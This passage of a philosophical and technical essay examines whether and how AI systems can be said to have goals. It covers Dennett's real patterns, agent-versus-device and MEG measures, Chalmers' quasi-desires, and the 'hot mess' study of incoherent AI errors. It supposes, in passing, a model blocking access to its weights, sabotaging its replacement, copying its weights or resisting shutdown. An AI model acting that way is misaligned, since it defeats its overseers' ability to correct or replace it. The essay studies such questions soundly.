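Some of these choices matter for language models. The boundary of an AI system might include the random number generator and the whole neural network, or only the network's last few layers. Language models usually pick their words at random, which seems to put them among the systems that no goal specifies uniquely. But if the random numbers count as an outside input, the same model is deterministic and the theorem gives it a goal. Likewise, a system that follows a fixed rule from inputs to outputs is adaptive if any change in output counts,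 but not if only a change in the rule does. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables the observer includes in a causal model of it.

Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument without a formal proof. They call the observer's choices arbitrary, but their examples don't quite support that word. A train's speed also depends on a reference frame, but once we choose the track as the frame, the speed of 100 kilometres an hour is a fact about the train. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest choosing frames by how well they explain or predict, which would make the choice much less arbitrary.

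Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their running example is a mouse that finds its way through a maze to a piece of cheese. The mouse might be after this particular piece, any cheese at all, or relief from hunger. It might want to eat the cheese now, or to claim it and eat it later. Rajcic and Søgaard call this the problem of granularity. Adding a condition to any description of a goal gives a slightly different goal, and the mouse's run may fit both. The same difficulty arises for a language model that stops someone from getting administrator access to its weights. It might be protecting itself or just trying to finish its current task without interruption.

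Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that looking inside a system won't settle the question. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that networks don't encode goals directly, and that many different sets of weights can realise the same goal.

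This experiment is weak evidence for their conclusion. If the networks had learned their tasks, running one on a few examples from each task would normally show which it had learned. So the weights contained the information, and the classifier failed to extract it. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the failure might come from the kind of classifier they used. Two artificial sorting tasks are also very different from anything we would normally call a goal.

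Granularity is a more serious problem, but many of the questions about the mouse have answers. We can swap the piece of cheese for another to find out whether the mouse wants that piece or any cheese, and we can feed it first to find out whether it is hungry. Each test rules out some descriptions of the goal, although there will always be finer distinctions that nobody has tested, and some on which the mouse's behaviour follows no clear pattern. This suggests that the mouse's goal is definite only down to a certain level of detail. Similarly, a person who wants a drink may not care about the shape of the glass, but we don't usually conclude that her thirst exists only in our description of her.

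### Ruling descriptions out

Even if many descriptions fit a system, some of them may still be objective. Infinitely many curves pass through any ten points on a graph, but they give different predictions for the eleventh. Similarly, descriptions of a system's goals can fit the same past behavior but predict different behavior in the future.

Shah (2018), in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, describes two programs that play noughts and crosses. One searches through the possible continuations for the best move under the rules. The other looks up its move in a huge table. They play identically, so any utility function that fits one program's games fits the other's. Then someone reverses the rules, so that three in a row loses. The searching program still plays perfectly, while the table program loses to any half-competent opponent. "It is trying to win" was a good description of the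 searching program, because it predicted what the program would do in a new situation, but a poor description of the table program, although no game under the old rules could have shown this.

A description that merely restates the behaviour fails this kind of test. The utility function in the two-line proof gives 1 to whatever the system does, so nobody can use it to predict behaviour they don't already know about. Fernandez compares it to explaining an event by saying that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it.

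A second reason to reject such descriptions is that simpler ones predict the same behaviour. Fernandez makes this point about the twitching robot, which a very short program could predict by printing "twitch" over and over. A far longer program could print the same thing by modelling the whole world, working out the consequences of every movement the robot might make, and picking the movement with the highest utility. Fernandez suggests that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour does so by modelling it as an expected utility maximiser. The twitching robot isn't goal-directed by this standard, even though it maximises a utility function perfectly.

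Fernandez also offers a standard that depends on the observer: a system seems goal-directed to you if treating it as a maximiser is your best way of predicting it. This suits a chess program, because asking what would win is a much easier way to guess its next move than working through the code on paper. Shah objected in the comments that this proves too much as an argument for AI risk. Many people without technical expertise can best predict a laptop by treating it as pursuing some goal, but they don't need to worry that their laptops will take over the world.

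Shah's objection works against the standard that depends on the observer but not against the one based on program length, because the length of the shortest program doesn't depend on how much a laptop's owner knows. The program-length standard is hard to apply to anything complicated, though, because nobody can work out the shortest program that predicts a large language model.

A rougher version of the test is still possible. Recording how often an AI model picks each option in every pair of the 500 outcomes would take 124,750 numbers. The Thurstonian model replaces them with 1,000, two for each outcome, and still predicts most choices it wasn't fitted to. A description that short would not work if the answers had no regularity, so the claim that all coherence comes from the description is too strong. But the 1,000 numbers summarize only answers to a questionnaire. They would work equally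 well for an AI model that grades outcomes from good to bad and never acts on those grades.

### What simplicity can't settle

Even a perfect record of a system's behaviour leaves its preferences ambiguous. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe this problem for humans, whose mistakes are systematic. Someone who buys a lottery ticket may love gambling or may misjudge the odds. To infer her preferences, an observer has to split her behaviour into a reward function, which scores each action she might take in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions and contains all her biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

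Suppose the observer knows what she would do in every possible situation. All the pairs of planner and reward function that fit her behaviour now make identical predictions, so the test that separated the two game-playing programs is no help. The obvious next step is to choose the simplest pair, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that three absurd pairs are always among the simplest:

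- She has no preferences, and her planner ignores the reward function and produces her behaviour anyway.
- She gets a reward for doing exactly what she does, and her planner always takes the highest immediate reward.
- She gets a penalty for doing exactly what she does, and her planner always takes the lowest immediate reward.

The second is the two-line proof again. All three are short because any sensible pair is enough to generate her behaviour, and a few more lines of code can turn that behaviour into one of the absurd pairs.

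Reversing both the reward function and the planner in a sensible account of someone's preferences and biases gives a program that produces the same behaviour and is hardly any longer. For example, a student who works hard and passes an exam might want to pass and be good at getting what she wants, or she might want to fail and be extraordinarily bad at it. Simplicity barely distinguishes these two accounts, although they imply opposite ways of helping her.

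These results assume a reasonable programming language. Changing the language changes every program length by at most a constant. Fernandez found this reassuring, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the constant can be arbitrarily large. Their claim that sensible accounts of human preferences are more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture supported by informal arguments. For instance, a full account would have to include the exact strength of every bias, and people disagree about what counts as a bias.

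The results don't refute Fernandez's standard for goal-directedness. If a system plans, the shortest program that predicts its behaviour may well plan too, however an observer labels the output. So simplicity might show that a system is pursuing something without showing whether a given feature of its behaviour is part of the goal or a mistake in pursuing it.

People nonetheless agree fairly often about what others want and when they act irrationally. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which preferences are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, and that they can't have learned these from observation alone. Broome's rule for splitting outcomes is one such assumption.

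Tests of language models need such assumptions too. The hypothetical model that chose A in 62 answers out of 100 and the first option in 88 might prefer A and have a strong bias towards whatever comes first. Or it might prefer to pick the first option and have a weak bias towards A. Fully specified, both accounts could predict the same answers under every order and wording. Most researchers would choose the account with a preference for A, because caring about an outcome makes more sense to them than caring about its place in a list. This assumption is safe for people, since we have long experience of human mistakes, but less safe for a language model, whose mistakes are often unlike ours.

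## The view that a goal is real when it improves prediction

Daniel Dennett accepted that behaviour can leave a system's goals ambiguous, but still thought goals were real. On this view, once we know how well a goal predicts what a system does, there is no further question about whether the system really has it. Researchers have since turned the idea into formulas that measure how much of a system's behaviour a goal explains.

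### Three ways to predict a chess computer

An observer can take three stances to predict a chess computer's next move. In the physical stance, they apply the laws of physics to the state of every transistor. In the design stance, they assume that the machine works as its designers intended, so they can follow the program and ignore the electronics. In the intentional stance, they treat the machine as a rational agent that wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and predict that it will play a good move.

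Each option takes less work than the one before but carries more risk of error. Dennett (1991) points out in *Real Patterns* that anyone can predict that a person will duck when a brick flies at them. It is hopeless to try to reach the same prediction by tracing photons from the brick to the eye, and then neurotransmitters from nerve to nerve.

Dennett's 1981 essay *True Believers*, quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), claims that a system that the intentional stance predicts well "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer". His book *The Intentional Stance* (1987) develops the position. On this account, beliefs and goals are like centres of gravity. Nobody could find a centre of gravity by taking an object apart, but physicists use them all the time. Dennett contrasts centres of gravity with "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he has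 ever lost. This point is defined just as precisely but is useless.

### Counting the bits

*Real Patterns* gives a more exact test of usefulness. Dennett printed six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots, using a program that alternated ten black dots with ten white ones and then added varying amounts of random noise. Sending one of these pictures dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the picture has little noise, sending the rule and a list of exceptions takes far fewer. According to Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full listing, whether or not anyone has thought of it. The noisiest picture has too many exceptions for the rule to shorten the description, so the stripes are not a real pattern there, even though the same program produced them.

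The same arithmetic works for goals. Suppose a system makes 1,000 moves, each to the left or the right, and 900 of them go towards a particular spot. Listing the moves takes one bit each, or 1,000 bits. Someone who knows the goal can expect each move to go towards it with probability 0.9. An efficient code spends log₂(1/p) bits on an event with probability p, so a move towards the goal costs about 0.152 bits and a move away from it costs about 3.322. The total is

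900 × 0.152 + 100 × 3.322 ≈ 469 bits

plus the cost of stating the goal. Attributing the goal therefore pays if stating it takes less than about 531 bits. (The code has to be a good one. Giving the position of each exception separately would take about ten bits apiece, which comes to 1,000 bits and wipes out the saving.)

At eight bits per character, 531 bits is enough for a 66-character sentence but not for the utility function from the two-line proof, because stating that function requires specifying all 1,000 moves, just as the full listing does. Dennett addresses a similar trick in a footnote. Someone could name a picture "F" and claim to have described it in one letter, but a system with a name for every possible picture of 900 dots would need names up to 900 bits long.

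A goal can also be described in more detail when it predicts better or the record is longer, because knowing the goal then saves more bits. If only 600 of the 1,000 moves went towards the spot, knowing the goal would save about 29 bits. If the record had only ten moves, nine of them towards the spot, knowing the goal would save 5.3 bits, less than the 6 needed to pick out one spot from 64.

However, beating the full listing is easy. If the spot lies at the far right, "it usually goes right" predicts the moves just as well without mentioning a goal. To show that a goal adds something, we have to compare it with descriptions that don't mention one.

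### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) distinguishes devices, which an observer describes by a rule from inputs to outputs, from agents, which an observer describes by what they are trying to achieve. A falling stone is easy to describe as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the temperature is too low" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple.

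The method starts with a list of possible devices and a list of possible goals, each with a prior weight. For each device, the observer calculates the probability that it would have produced the observed moves, then averages these probabilities using the weights. Call the result D. Doing the same for agents with each goal gives A. An agent here takes a best action most of the time and makes a mistake with probability ε, and the calculation averages over different values of ε as well. If agents and devices start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

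P(agent | moves) = A / (A + D)

This is equivalent to comparing description lengths. With a hypothesis that gives the record probability p, an observer can encode the record in log₂(1/p) bits. So if the agent description is ten bits shorter, the odds in its favour are 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to one.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the four balloons. The possible devices chose each move from only two facts, the kind of cell in front of the triangle and the direction of its last move. Converted from natural logarithms into bits, the two descriptions of each path had these lengths:

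| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 121 | 104 |
| Towards magenta, then to green (one goal allowed) | 93 | 133 |
| Towards magenta, then to green (switching allowed) | 93 | 44 |
| 100 random moves | 204 | 208 |

Most of the results match common sense. The triangle that took almost twice as many steps as necessary still counted as an agent, because a simple device would be very unlikely to reach such an awkward spot.

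No single goal explains the path with two targets, so the device description is shorter if only one goal is allowed. Orseau and colleagues then let the agent change goals, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t, so switches become less likely over time. Each switch lengthens the description, but one switch adds far less than treating half the path as mistakes. A system can therefore have goals in this sense without having one goal that covers everything it does. If it switched every few steps, though, the length added by the switches would cancel out the length saved by using goals.

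The random path shows a weakness of the formula. Each move is a choice among four directions, so a plain listing of 100 moves takes 200 bits. The agent and device descriptions are both longer than that, so the path has no pattern by Dennett's test. The formula still gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, because it allows only those two options. The results also depend on which agents and devices are compared. The agents plan with a full map and the devices react to one cell, so the agent description may win partly because the devices have too little information.

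### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how far a system's behaviour supports a given goal, instead of sorting systems into those with goals and those without. In their example, a mouse is in the middle of a corridor, and cheese is equally likely to be at the left or right end. They calculate the mouse's "maximum entropy goal-directedness", or MEG, in three steps.

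1. Choose the decision to explain (which way the mouse runs) and a utility function over its results (+1 for getting the cheese, −1 for missing it).
2. For every level of success the mouse could achieve, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This lets the mouse be clumsy, and assumes nothing about it beyond the goal and the level of success. In this example the mouse runs towards the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β), where β measures how reliably it pursues the goal.
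3. Pick the β that best predicts the mouse's actual behaviour. MEG is the average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gives to the mouse's choices, minus the same figure for random guessing.

For a mouse that runs to the cheese 80% of the time, the best β is ln 2, since 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8. The average log-probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always runs to the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one two-way choice. These figures use natural logarithms, and in bits the maximum is 1. A mouse that runs to the cheese 90% of the time has an MEG of 0.531 bits per run, or 531 bits over 1,000 runs. In cases like this, MEG is the saving from the earlier example, before subtracting the bits needed to state the goal.

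MEG is zero for a mouse that runs at random. It is also zero whenever a system can't affect the outcome it supposedly aims for. A barometer's needle tracks the chance of rain well, but moving the needle doesn't change the weather, so the needle has no goal-directedness towards rain. MEG with respect to cheese is also zero for a mouse that always runs left. We can predict this mouse perfectly, but it gets the cheese half the time, as often as if it ran at random, so assuming that it wants cheese doesn't help predict what it does. Likewise, a language model that always picks the first option would score zero for preferring any outcome, provided each outcome comes first equally often.

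MEG requires that a system can affect its goal, which creates a problem for questionnaires like the one in *Utility Engineering*. Picking "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" does not reduce poverty, so a model's answers, taken literally, have zero MEG with respect to poverty. A researcher can get a positive score only by using an imaginary world in which answers bring about the outcomes they describe, which amounts to assuming that the model treats its answers as having those effects.

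A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets the maximum score of 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, and note that a minus sign could distinguish avoiding from seeking. So a high score shows that behaviour is organised around something, but not whether the system seeks or avoids it.

If the researchers don't know the goal, they can search a class of utility functions for the one with the highest MEG. They tried this in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where a system has to reach a goal square without the wind blowing it off a cliff. As the system's moves became more random, its MEG fell towards zero, both for the true goal and for the best goal the search could find. When they enlarged the goal region from one square to four, MEG for the true goal fell, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence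 that the system was trying to reach it. MEG for the best goal in the search stayed high, because the system always headed for the nearest squares and so looked as if those squares in particular were its goal. This is the granularity problem that Rajcic and Søgaard raised, and here the search was biased towards the narrower goal.

A system can also have a high MEG for something it pursues only as a means to another goal. If a system affects next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, its MEG for tomorrow is at least as high as its MEG for next week. This helps people test AI systems because evidence of long-term goals may show up early, but it also makes a system's ultimate goal harder to identify.

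MEG does not penalise complicated goals, so it needs another way to rule out utility functions that merely copy the behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues recommend leaving the system's own actions out of the variables that the goal can be about, because every deterministic system scores the maximum when they are included. They therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes would tell us little. This is a serious limitation for chatbots, which often only write text. It matters less for an AI agent that edits files or spends money, because a researcher can test whether the agent is directed towards some state of the files or the bank account. But the researcher has to think of the right variable, and a low score may only mean that the system has a goal nobody measured.

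### When two observers find different patterns

Dennett's test allows more than one real pattern in the same data. Suppose Jones bets on a series of dots using a simple rule that allows for many errors, while Brown uses a complicated rule with fewer errors. Both can get rich. If Brown calls Jones's pattern an illusion, Jones can reply that nobody makes money by betting on an illusion. Dennett agrees with Jones to this extent. He rules out astrology by the same standard, because nobody has got rich by betting on astrological patterns, though people have by selling them.

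Sometimes we can combine rival patterns. Take the hypothetical model that chose A in 62 answers out of 100 and the first option in 88. Listing its answers takes 100 bits. Knowing that it picks A 62% of the time reduces this to about 96, which barely offsets the bits needed to state the rule. Knowing that it picks the first option 88% of the time reduces it to 53, and using a separate rate for each order of the options reduces it to 40. The preference for A saves little on its own, but it saves another 13 bits once we account for order. By this standard both patterns are real, and "it prefers A" was a poor summary because it left out the bigger one.

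Other conflicts may have no such resolution. In another of Dennett's examples, Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella differently. Their predictions about her mostly agree and have been equally accurate overall, but Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones doesn't. If she does, Jones can treat it as noise, just as Brown did after wrongly predicting her dinner order. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared such interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which are two ways of reporting the same facts. Dennett thinks the comparison fails because Brown and Jones make different predictions, but he holds that there may still be no deeper fact about which of them has described Ella's actual beliefs.

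This view is consistent, but it isn't much help to anyone responsible for Ella, or for an AI system. Two accounts of a model's goals could predict its behavior equally well on a million ordinary tasks and give different predictions about whether it would sabotage its own replacement. That one case would barely affect their average accuracy. Dennett concedes that someone who examined Ella in enough physical detail just beforehand would see that Brown was about to be right. That means giving up the intentional stance for one that takes more work, which may well be worthwhile when a mistake would be disastrous.

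### Lookup tables and limited observers

Another objection is that a system could pass these tests without containing anything that resembles a goal. The program that plays noughts and crosses from a table passes them as long as the rules stay the same. Orseau and colleagues accept this sort of result. One part of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, picks strong moves by reacting to the board, without searching ahead. They think the intentional stance suits it because "it wants to win at Go" is short, whereas a full description of how it works would be mostly a huge list of numbers.

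Dennett replies that an orderly pattern doesn't need a cause with the same structure. Birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics, though nothing in a bird represents those principles. Jerry Fodor, Dennett's main opponent on this point, held that beliefs are real only if they correspond to structures in the brain, something like sentences in an inner language. Dennett thinks this could turn out to be true, but that the success of everyday psychology doesn't depend on it.

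A table with a reply to every possible 20-word message, from a vocabulary of 10,000, would also be too large to build, since it would need 10⁸⁰ entries, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any system that handles such messages well must therefore use regularities in them, but it could still be a patchwork of shortcuts that works on familiar cases and fails on others. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only the situations in which they observe the system, and that two almost identical systems can get very different scores if one early move leads them to different situations. They suggest that changing the situation might separate true goals from ones that just happen to fit. Shah's example of noughts and crosses with reversed rules makes this kind of change.

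A harder problem is that a description's usefulness depends on who is using it. Dennett illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. People have shown how to build a working computer out of these cells, and it could play chess. An observer who knew the rule and the starting position could predict every cell perfectly without mentioning chess, but would have to track trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who sees that the pattern is playing chess can predict its next move by looking for a good one. Treating the pattern as a chess player, which Dennett calls taking the intentional stance, would save hardly any worthwhile effort for an observer with unlimited time.

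The formal versions have the same difficulty. Without a penalty for computing time, a device description can include a program that works out what an agent would do, so it need never be longer than the agent description by more than the fixed length of that program. Orseau and colleagues therefore consider penalizing computing time. But if the penalty applies to devices and not to agents' planning, everything may look like an agent, so they suggest giving agents a handicap. Whether a borderline system counts as an agent then depends partly on the size of the handicap.

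Dennett can answer that the pattern is there whether or not an observer needs it, and that once we decide how much effort a prediction may take, it is a matter of fact which description predicts best. This seems right, but it makes the claim "the model has this goal" less permanent than it sounds. Better tools for looking inside language models could make another description more accurate for the same effort, which would weaken the case for the goal even though the model hadn't changed.

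### Applying the view to language models

Interpretationist theories hold that to have beliefs and desires is to be interpretable as having them. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers proposes a cautious version for language models, calling the systems that people chat with "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A system has a quasi-desire if its behaviour makes sense on the assumption that it has the desire, whether or not it really has that desire. Chalmers acknowledges that models are often inconsistent but thinks they have enough of a consistent core to support many such attributions.

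The blog post *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) finds the terms useful for describing Claude, which had recently been sending appreciative emails to famous computer scientists, as quasi-desiring to do so. The post also notes that the proposal is a definition, not a discovery. Researchers can use it to discuss a model's goals without first settling what minds are, but they can't use it to determine how strong or stable any quasi-desire is.

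Keeling and Street (2026), in *What's it like to be a chat?*, use *Real Patterns* to defend the stronger conclusion that the characters in conversations with language models exist and have beliefs, desires and intentions. The philosopher Jonathan Birch regards the lasting companion in a chat as an illusion, partly because data centres in different cities may handle successive replies. Keeling and Street answer that the character belongs to the conversation, and that the user and the model produce it together, much as players do in Dungeons & Dragons. In their view, nobody could feasibly predict the conversation from the model's computations and the user's neurons alone, but attributing a mind to the character makes prediction easy.

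That comparison rather favors the character, because it sets "it wants to help me" against a description of every computation. The alternative could instead be "it writes the kind of reply that human raters preferred in training", which mentions no desires of the character and may predict many replies just as well. Orseau and colleagues compared descriptions of systems as agents with rival descriptions of a similar kind, and Keeling and Street's argument would be stronger with such a comparison.

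Goldstein and Levinstein reach a more tentative conclusion in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026). They find good evidence that language models represent the world. For example, researchers trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and could then read the state of each square from its internal activity with an error rate of 1.7%. Having desires requires more than representing the world. For an interpretationist, a model's outputs must also be stable enough that pursuing goals is the best explanation of them. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the behaviour of models in games suggestive but the evidence as a whole inconclusive.

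DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretationism attributes mental states to AI systems that don't have them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that language models can have the intentions that meaningful speech requires. Millière and Buckner (2026) report in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that philosophers remain deeply divided over such questions. Someone who only wants to predict what a model will do can set much of this dispute aside, since a quasi-desire to copy its own weights would be worrying whether or not the model had real desires.

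A practical objection, harder to set aside, is that we have less evidence about what a language model wants and believes than we do for an animal. We can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or safety, and then work out from its actions what it believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that nobody has a comparable list of drives for language models. In an ordinary chat, a model also does nothing except produce text. If a man says he has no money and then pays for dinner, we go by what he did, but if a chatbot contradicts itself, we have only two statements and no obvious reason to treat either as its real view.

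Looking inside the model might help to break such ties. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) notes that philosophers have gradually moved away from interpreting people by behaviour alone. He proposes working out an AI system's beliefs and goals from its computations as well as its behaviour. The long-term aim is a "thought log" with entries such as "Goal: I win this game of chess". In the Othello work, researchers changed the internal activity that corresponded to a black piece so that it corresponded to a white one, and the model's moves changed accordingly. This shows that the model was using the information, which a correlation alone could not show.

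But most of these methods find something like beliefs. Chalmers notes that one popular technique for locating facts in a network doesn't yet apply to goals. The difference between beliefs and goals is vital for safety, since expecting a war is very different from wanting one. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that internal evidence can't identify goals without behavioural evidence. To call an internal state a goal, a researcher has to show that it steers what the model does across many situations, which is possible only if the model behaves consistently enough.

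## The view that models fail by inconsistency, not by pursuing wrong goals

Some researchers expect that when a very capable AI model does something harmful, it will usually be making a blunder it wouldn't repeat, not steadily pursuing a wrong goal. The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) set out this view in the essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. Sohl-Dickstein doubts that smarter systems are more single-minded, as the familiar story of AI catastrophe assumes when it has a superintelligent system pursue a slightly wrong goal at everyone's expense. The reason for this doubt is that people seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they pursue conflicting aims and sabotage their own plans. Sohl-Dickstein also argues that when language models misbehave, they are almost never following a clear goal of their own. Their actions are badly thought out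 and depend on small details of the prompt and on chance.

### Ranking sixty entities

To test the idea, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 people who had research experience in neuroscience, machine learning or both, and who did not know the hypothesis. Four of them compiled a list of 60 machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people, including one of those four, ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence.

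Among living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models alike, entities ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. The raters largely agreed about intelligence, but their coherence rankings differed greatly. This may be because the definition of coherence combined several criteria. Raters had to consider how well an entity's behaviour fits a single fixed utility function, how well it fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". These criteria can conflict, since a woman with a job, three children and a hobby fits a single simple goal much worse than a thermostat does, without necessarily undermining herself.

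Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot and suggests another way it could mislead. Crows might be as coherent as sea anemones and only look less so because we understand fewer of a crow's actions. Sohl-Dickstein also concedes that a less coherent entity can be more effective, since effectiveness is roughly total capability times the fraction applied coherently. An entity with 100 units of capability that applies 30% of them coherently has an effectiveness of 30, compared with 8 for an entity with 10 units that applies 80%.

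So the survey is better evidence of how six people understood a difficult question than of how AI behaves. A footnote in the essay is more useful because it restates the theory as a claim about bias and variance, which researchers can measure.

### Splitting error in two

A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high has bias. One whose readings jump around the true weight has variance. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied this distinction to AI models. (Sohl-Dickstein is one of the co-authors, and the work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.) For each question they split a model's average error into two parts:

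error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much single answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the fraction of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose the right answer to a question is A, and a model picks A in 60% of attempts and B in the other 40%. We can write each attempt as a list of numbers, with 1 for the option it picked and 0 for the rest, and measure error as the squared distance from the list for A.

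1. The average answer is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so bias² is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.4)² = 0.32.
2. An attempt that picks B has an error of 1² + 1² = 2, and one that picks A has none, so the average error is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8.
3. Variance is the remainder, 0.48, and error-incoherence is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6.

A model that picks B every time has an error-incoherence of 0, because all its error is bias.

The result of 0.6 matches the model's accuracy because error-incoherence always equals accuracy on a question that the model either gets right or answers in one particular wrong way. Over many such questions, error-incoherence is the chance that a second attempt would succeed where a first one failed. That is useful to know, but it is very different from what most people mean by incoherence. For example, a model that gets every question right 99% of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.99.

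### What Hägele and colleagues measured

They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's open Qwen3 models. All of these can reason at length in writing before they answer. They were among the leading reasoning models when the team did the research in summer 2025, but none is near the frontier now.

The tasks included graduate-level science questions from GPQA, the MMLU exam, and SWE-bench, in which models fix real software problems. There were also safety questions, such as whether a model would accept being switched off. The team collected at least 30 attempts per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten different sets of example questions in the prompt and made three attempts with each, so the variance there includes the effect of the prompt as well as chance.

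| Task | What they compared between attempts | Target |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU | The chosen letter, or a probability for each option | The correct answer |
| SWE-bench | A list of which software tests the code passes | Passing every test |
| Safety questions with options | The chosen letter | The answer marked as safe |
| Open-ended safety questions | A list of numbers summarising the text | None |
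| Synthetic optimiser | The final position | The lowest point |

For the synthetic optimiser, they trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl. They then had each network generate its own descent from 4,096 starting points. Here, "variance" refers to differences between starting points rather than between repeated attempts. The networks always produced their most probable next token, so a second run from the same point should follow the same path.

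### Longer reasoning

Hägele and colleagues found that errors became more inconsistent as reasoning got longer. They divided questions into equal groups by how long a model reasoned about them on average. Error-incoherence rose from the short groups to the long ones for every frontier model they tested. On SWE-bench, it rose with the number of actions a model took. In Qwen3, error-incoherence and the rate at which it rose with reasoning length were nearly the same for all model sizes, even though the larger models made fewer errors.

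A commenter on a critical blog post about the paper called this rise trivial, arguing that models make more mistakes on harder tasks and mistakes count as variance. But mistakes count as variance only if they change between attempts. When a question has one tempting wrong answer, making the question harder lowers accuracy and therefore lowers error-incoherence. So the rise means that either the few errors on short-reasoning questions tend to be the same every time, or models give several different wrong answers to long-reasoning questions.

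Difficulty is a confounder, because models reason for longer about harder questions. To control for it, the team split the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than that question's median and those with less. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half. They found the same pattern on SWE-bench when they split attempts by number of actions.

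The correlation between longer reasoning and less consistent errors is the best evidence in the paper, but it doesn't show that reasoning at length makes a model inconsistent. A question may have only one or two answers that a short argument can make plausible, and several more that need a long argument. Answers would then vary more across long attempts, whichever model was answering. Or the model may keep reasoning because it is already uncertain which answer is right. When the researchers raised the reasoning budget, the setting for how much a model should think, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This fits the idea that long reasoning is partly a symptom of uncertainty. The correlation is useful for predicting what errors on long tasks will look like, whatever its cause.

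### Larger models

The results on model size are much less clear. Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of different sizes on MMLU questions, grouped by how long the largest model reasoned about them. On easy questions, error-incoherence fell as models got larger. On the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, though they describe the rise as noisy. Bias shrank at about the same rate in every group, but variance shrank much more slowly on the hardest questions, so variance made up more of the remaining error. Results were similar on GPQA and for Google's Gemma 3 models, but Meta's Llama 3 was an exception on the hardest MMLU questions.

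The paper's abstract nonetheless emphasises that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings". RobertM (2026) responded sharply in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, posted on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk. RobertM points out that error-incoherence in the Gemma 3 models fell as the models got larger in four of the five groups of MMLU questions and rose only slightly in the fifth, and considers the upward slopes for Qwen3 to be noise.

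Two other results in the paper suggest that more capable systems are more incoherent. One is from the 2023 survey, which measured something else. The other is from the synthetic optimiser, where larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues interpret this as the networks learning the right objective before learning to pursue it reliably. RobertM objects that the small networks missed the lowest point because they couldn't follow the path to it, not because they were aiming at something else.

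That objection also applies to the exam questions. A model that always answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia makes an error of pure bias, but it has a false belief rather than a wrong goal. On most of these tasks, low error-incoherence therefore isn't evidence of misaligned goals, and a shift from bias to variance may only mean that a model has fewer fixed misconceptions.

In a reply under the post, a co-author maintained that the optimiser and the survey show a robust positive relationship, but drew a more modest overall conclusion that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent. The evidence supports that conclusion, but not the original theory that more intelligent systems are generally less coherent.

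### What counts as the same failure

Error-incoherence looks like a property of the model, but it depends on several choices about how to describe the model's answers.

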